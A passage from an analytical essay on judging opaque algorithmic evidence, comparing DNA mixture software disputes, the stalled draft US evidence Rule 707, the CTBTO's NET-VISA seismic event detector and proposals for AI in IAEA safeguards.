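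Thompson compared the two calculations place by place and found that the programs had used different settings, estimates of how much DNA each person had contributed, and thresholds for ignoring small peaks. At some places TrueAllele had also used an improvised procedure to assign a ratio. Thompson concluded that such results rest on "a lattice of contestable assumptions". Defenders of STRmix answered that the programs had started from different data, and that making the data more similar brought the results closer. This is a reasonable defence of the software, but a court that received only one report would not have known how much the result depended on such choices. The judge held a hearing but never ruled on the evidence, and the case did not go to trial.

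The programs usually agree more closely than this. On 48 mock samples, TrueAllele and STRmix reached the same broad result in about 91% of 152 comparisons. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a 2026 review, reports that STRmix and the open-source program EuroForMix generally gave ratios for mixtures within a factor of ten of each other.

Laboratories can test the programs because they can mix DNA from known donors. In *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, Riman, Iyer and Vallone (2021) ran 428 mixtures of DNA from two, three or four people through STRmix and EuroForMix. They gave both programs the same peaks, number of contributors and population frequencies, so that differences in these inputs could not explain differences in the results.

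Such tests can also check whether a program's likelihood ratios are sound. If its probabilities are right, it should favour the wrong answer by a factor of 1,000 or more in at most one test in 1,000. This is because any such result is at least 1,000 times less probable under the true explanation than under the false one, and the probabilities under the false one cannot add up to more than 1. Directly checking the error rate implied by a factor of 1.2 million would therefore take millions of samples. The largest study in the 2026 review combined 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories and found that STRmix performed consistently. Even a perfect score on 2,825 independent comparisons would show, with 95% confidence, only that the program errs less than about once in 940 comparisons.

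### Who may read the source code

Validation measures how often a program is wrong, and its source code can show why. Several developers treat the code as a trade secret, and American courts have disagreed about whether a defendant may see it. In 2015, a California appeals court ruled in *People v. Chubbs* that the defendant had not shown a strong enough need to see TrueAllele's code to override its trade-secret protection. In 2021, a New Jersey appeals court in *State v. Pickett* granted the defence's expert access to the code, under a protective order restricting its wider release.

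Developers argue that tests on known samples are more informative than thousands of lines of code. Defendants have a good answer in the history of these programs. In 2015, the authorities in Queensland, Australia, disclosed that a coding error in STRmix had affected results in 60 cases. In a federal case in New York, a defence expert who read the code of the city's own DNA program found a function, previously unknown to the defence, that discarded some data. Neither discovery proves that the programs were generally unreliable, but they show that a validated program can contain a mistake that outsiders find only by examining the code.

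Access to code would help much less with a neural network. The DNA programs contain equations that people wrote, so an expert can ask whether a particular equation is right. A cask detector's code mainly multiplies millions of numbers learned in training. A state's expert would need those numbers, the training pictures and permission to run the model on new examples.

### The stalled American rule on machine evidence

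In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires whoever calls an expert to show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient data and on reliable methods, reliably applied. The rule also applies to experts who use artificial intelligence, but it does not clearly cover a witness who presents a program's output without knowing how the program works.

In November 2024, the judiciary's advisory committee on evidence agreed to draft a rule to fill this gap. Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024) gave a DNA program's conclusions as an example of evidence the rule would cover. The proposed Rule 707 would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. The committee published it for comment in August 2025, held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according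 to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026).

On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to take the rule forward for now. Its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that most commentators found the term "machine-generated" too broad. Some saw no need for a rule yet, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that such evidence was already appearing in criminal cases. Commentators also disagreed about whether courts should ever admit such evidence without an expert.

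The committee's revised draft covers only artificial intelligence and requires advance notice to the other side. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. In an accompanying note, the committee advises judges to ask:

- whether the training data represent the people or things in the case
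- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing side have access to the system
- whether the opposing side has learned enough about how and why it works

Under the note, when nobody can explain a system, the judge should usually find that the party offering its output has not shown the method to be reliable. That party can overcome the problem if an expert describes the training and shows, for example through validation studies, that the error rate is low.

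Even then, the committee worried that a jury could not watch a lawyer cross-examine a program. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from a business-backed group of lawyers, asked the committee to consider whether the other side can properly test such evidence at trial if no expert appears. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) summarises a different solution from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin. Courts generally do not let witnesses repeat what another person told them, because that is hearsay, and Bellin would extend the rule to what an artificial intelligence told them. A police officer could then not testify that ChatGPT had identified the culprit, although courts could still admit some outputs under existing exceptions. Furman's committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit, because the usual remedy for hearsay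 is to cross-examine the original speaker.

The committee also has a working draft on forged images and recordings. A party that calls an item a forgery made with generative artificial intelligence would first have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not genuine. Under this rule, North Korea's unsupported claim in 1993 that the American satellite pictures were fake would not have been enough to start an inquiry.

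None of this is law. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Western District of Oklahoma's *Public Notice* (2026) shows that when the judiciary asked for comments on new proposals in August 2026, the evidence rules listed were 104 and 902, not 707. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version of Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled further discussion for October, but by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

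### How the test-ban organisation finds explosions

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, but a preparatory organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, already runs a worldwide monitoring network. Its stations record vibrations in the ground, sound waves in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles and gases. Software identifies when a wave seems to have reached a station, and the CTBTO's International Data Centre must work out which arrivals came from the same event.

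This is hard because earthquakes happen constantly, and passing lorries, storms and mining blasts also produce signals. The older software groups signals whose arrival times fit a common source. In 2009, the computer scientists Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth began to develop NET-VISA, which treats the task as a probability problem.

NET-VISA contains a model of how events produce recordings. The model specifies how often events of each size occur in each region, how fast waves travel, how likely each station is to detect them and how often that station registers a false arrival. People wrote its structure, and the program estimated many of its numbers from past records. To explain a new set of arrivals, the program proposes an event, adjusts its time, place and size, and reassigns arrivals to it. It deletes the event if the recordings are more probable without it.

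A station's failure to detect anything also counts as evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that an explosion of a certain size would have a 90% chance of registering at each of four stations, and that noise would produce a matching arrival at any one of them 5% of the time. Each detection multiplies the odds of a real event by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18, and each missing detection multiplies them by 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.11. If the prior odds of an event at that place and time were 1 to 10,000, four detections would raise the probability to about 91%, but three detections and one missing detection would raise it to only about 6%. A seismologist can question any of these figures, for instance by showing that the station that detected nothing was faulty that day.

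The developers tested NET-VISA against the bulletin that the CTBTO's analysts produce by checking and correcting the automatic results. In 2013, the developers reported that NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer of the analysts' events than the existing software did. It also found many events that the analysts had missed. A test against the bulletin counts these as false alarms even though they are real. Denser regional networks can help show whether such events are real, because they record small earthquakes that distant stations barely detect. The data centre later added NET-VISA to its operations, where analysts still decide which events enter the reviewed bulletin.

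Member states do not have to accept the bulletin. They can obtain the raw recordings as well as the processed results, analyse them with their own software and add data from their own stations. If two governments disagree about an event, their seismologists can examine the same recordings. The treaty also leaves the final judgement on what an event was to the states, so NET-VISA is only used to find and locate events. Anyone with the data and the skill to use them can correct its mistakes. Many governments have few seismologists, so they may have to rely on an ally or a university to check the results.

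### What advisers have proposed for the IAEA

The exception in the draft American rule resembles the advice of the IAEA workshop in January 2025, which called for rigorous validation of systems that people cannot fully explain. But the workshop set no error rate and did not say who should do the testing. It also opposed letting software judge compliance, and did not offer validation as a way to allow it.

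An earlier American project considered a much more ambitious system. Murphy and Barr's *Establishing Ethical Guidelines for Applying Artificial Intelligence to IAEA Safeguards* describes hypothetical software in 2031 that would trace vehicles in satellite video, detect unusual routes and search public records, social media and scientific papers about the places they led to. A central program would then estimate the likelihood of misuse or diversion. In September 2022, 15 specialists used an existing certification scheme for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy to discuss what such a system would need.

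The participants thought member states would worry about false accusations, unjustified bias, the handling of their data and not knowing who was accountable. They favoured records, audits, a clear statement of the system's purpose and regular human checks for bias. They rated the parts that searched social media and public records as high impact, partly because the software might confuse people with the same name.

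These requirements are sensible, but every workshop participant came from the US Department of Energy, so they reflect what Americans expected other governments to want. A government that had faced an IAEA investigation might have asked for more. Murphy and Barr recommend adding measurable criteria and involving a broader group, including international experts and the IAEA. The participants also did not settle how much information the IAEA should share with states, which matters most to a state that wants to contest a result.

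### Are validated error rates enough?

People rely on many methods they cannot explain. A doctor may prescribe a drug because trials show that it works, even if nobody knows exactly how. On this view, the IAEA should judge a program by how often it is wrong, regardless of whether anyone can follow it. An error rate measured on fair tests is harder to dispute than an explanation, which can be persuasive but false. Using error rates also gives every state the same protection, whatever an analyst thinks of its government.

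The argument works well for DNA and earthquakes, where test cases are plentiful. As Thompson recommends, a DNA laboratory can prepare a test mixture as faint and complicated as the one in the case. The IAEA can do the same for narrow tasks, such as finding casks in camera footage, but it has no comparable set of test cases for secret enrichment plants. Even a sound error rate describes a whole class of results, so an accused state could only reply that its own case must be one of the exceptions.

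### Does a contested finding need a model people can follow?

Thompson's comparison is the best argument for requiring one. He could trace the gap between 24 and 1.2 million to particular thresholds and settings because both programs calculated a ratio for each place in the genome. From error rates alone, he could have learned that one of the programs had probably overstated its result, but not where. A critic can challenge NET-VISA's results in the same way, one station at a time. An accused state could similarly accept most of a calculation and dispute the step it considers wrong, as North Korea did when it argued that old waste had mixed with new.

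The main objection to requiring a model people can follow is that it may be less accurate. A simple cask detector based on colour and size would be easy to explain, but a coat of paint could fool it. Few governors could follow NET-VISA's equations, so in practice they would rely on experts. The requirement is still useful if the accused state's experts can follow the model, but they would also need the data the agency put into it, which the state may not be allowed to see.

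### Using an opaque tool only to find other evidence

A third approach is to use the program only to find other evidence, so that nobody has to decide whether to trust the program's output. Police may follow an anonymous tip to a warehouse, but in court they rely on what they found there. Similarly, the IAEA could use an opaque model to help choose where to look, and report only evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as a picture, a document or a sample. The CTBTO's analysts use NET-VISA in much this way, checking the recordings behind a proposed event before they accept it.

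This approach can exclude good evidence. No analyst can confirm a likelihood ratio for a faint mixture of four people's DNA by looking at the chart, so a court that applied the approach strictly would have to reject much DNA evidence. A future model might combine thousands of trade records into a strong indication of a secret plant, even though no single record looked suspicious. The IAEA could still use that result to ask for access, which requires less certainty than an accusation.

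The approach also cannot support a conclusion that the agency found no sign of undeclared activity, because that conclusion depends on what the program did not flag. The first and third approaches therefore serve different purposes, since independent evidence matters most when the agency accuses a state, while measured miss rates matter most when it reports no sign of undeclared activity.

### Where the comparisons break down

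An American judge can exclude unreliable evidence before a jury hears it. No judge does this for the Board of Governors, whose members hear the evidence, weigh it and vote on the consequences. They also represent governments with interests in the result. A rule like 707 could guide the Secretariat when it drafts a report, but it could not stop a governor from relying on a weak finding or ignoring a strong one.

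The legal standards also apply to different questions. Under the draft rule, a court decides whether a method is more likely than not reliable, and a jury must still decide whether the defendant is guilty beyond reasonable doubt. The Board can act under paragraph 19 merely because the agency cannot verify that there was no diversion. The agency should not need courtroom proof to report that inspectors cannot get into a building.

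A state may address the Board and submit written objections, but it cannot cross-examine the inspector or programmer behind a finding. If a safeguards official told the governors in a technical briefing that a program had rated a site 93% likely to be an enrichment plant, the official would be like the witness in Furman's report who "pressed the button" without knowing how the system works. A governor could question the official, but the state would have no right to make the official answer its questions.

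Confidentiality restricts the IAEA more than it restricts a court or the CTBTO. A court can order a company to show its code to a defence expert and forbid the expert to pass it on. The CTBTO can share its recordings because ground vibrations reveal few industrial secrets. The IAEA can give an accused state camera pictures from its own facilities or a duplicate of a sample, but it may not be able to show that state the foreign documents that a program ranked or the footage from other countries used to train a model.
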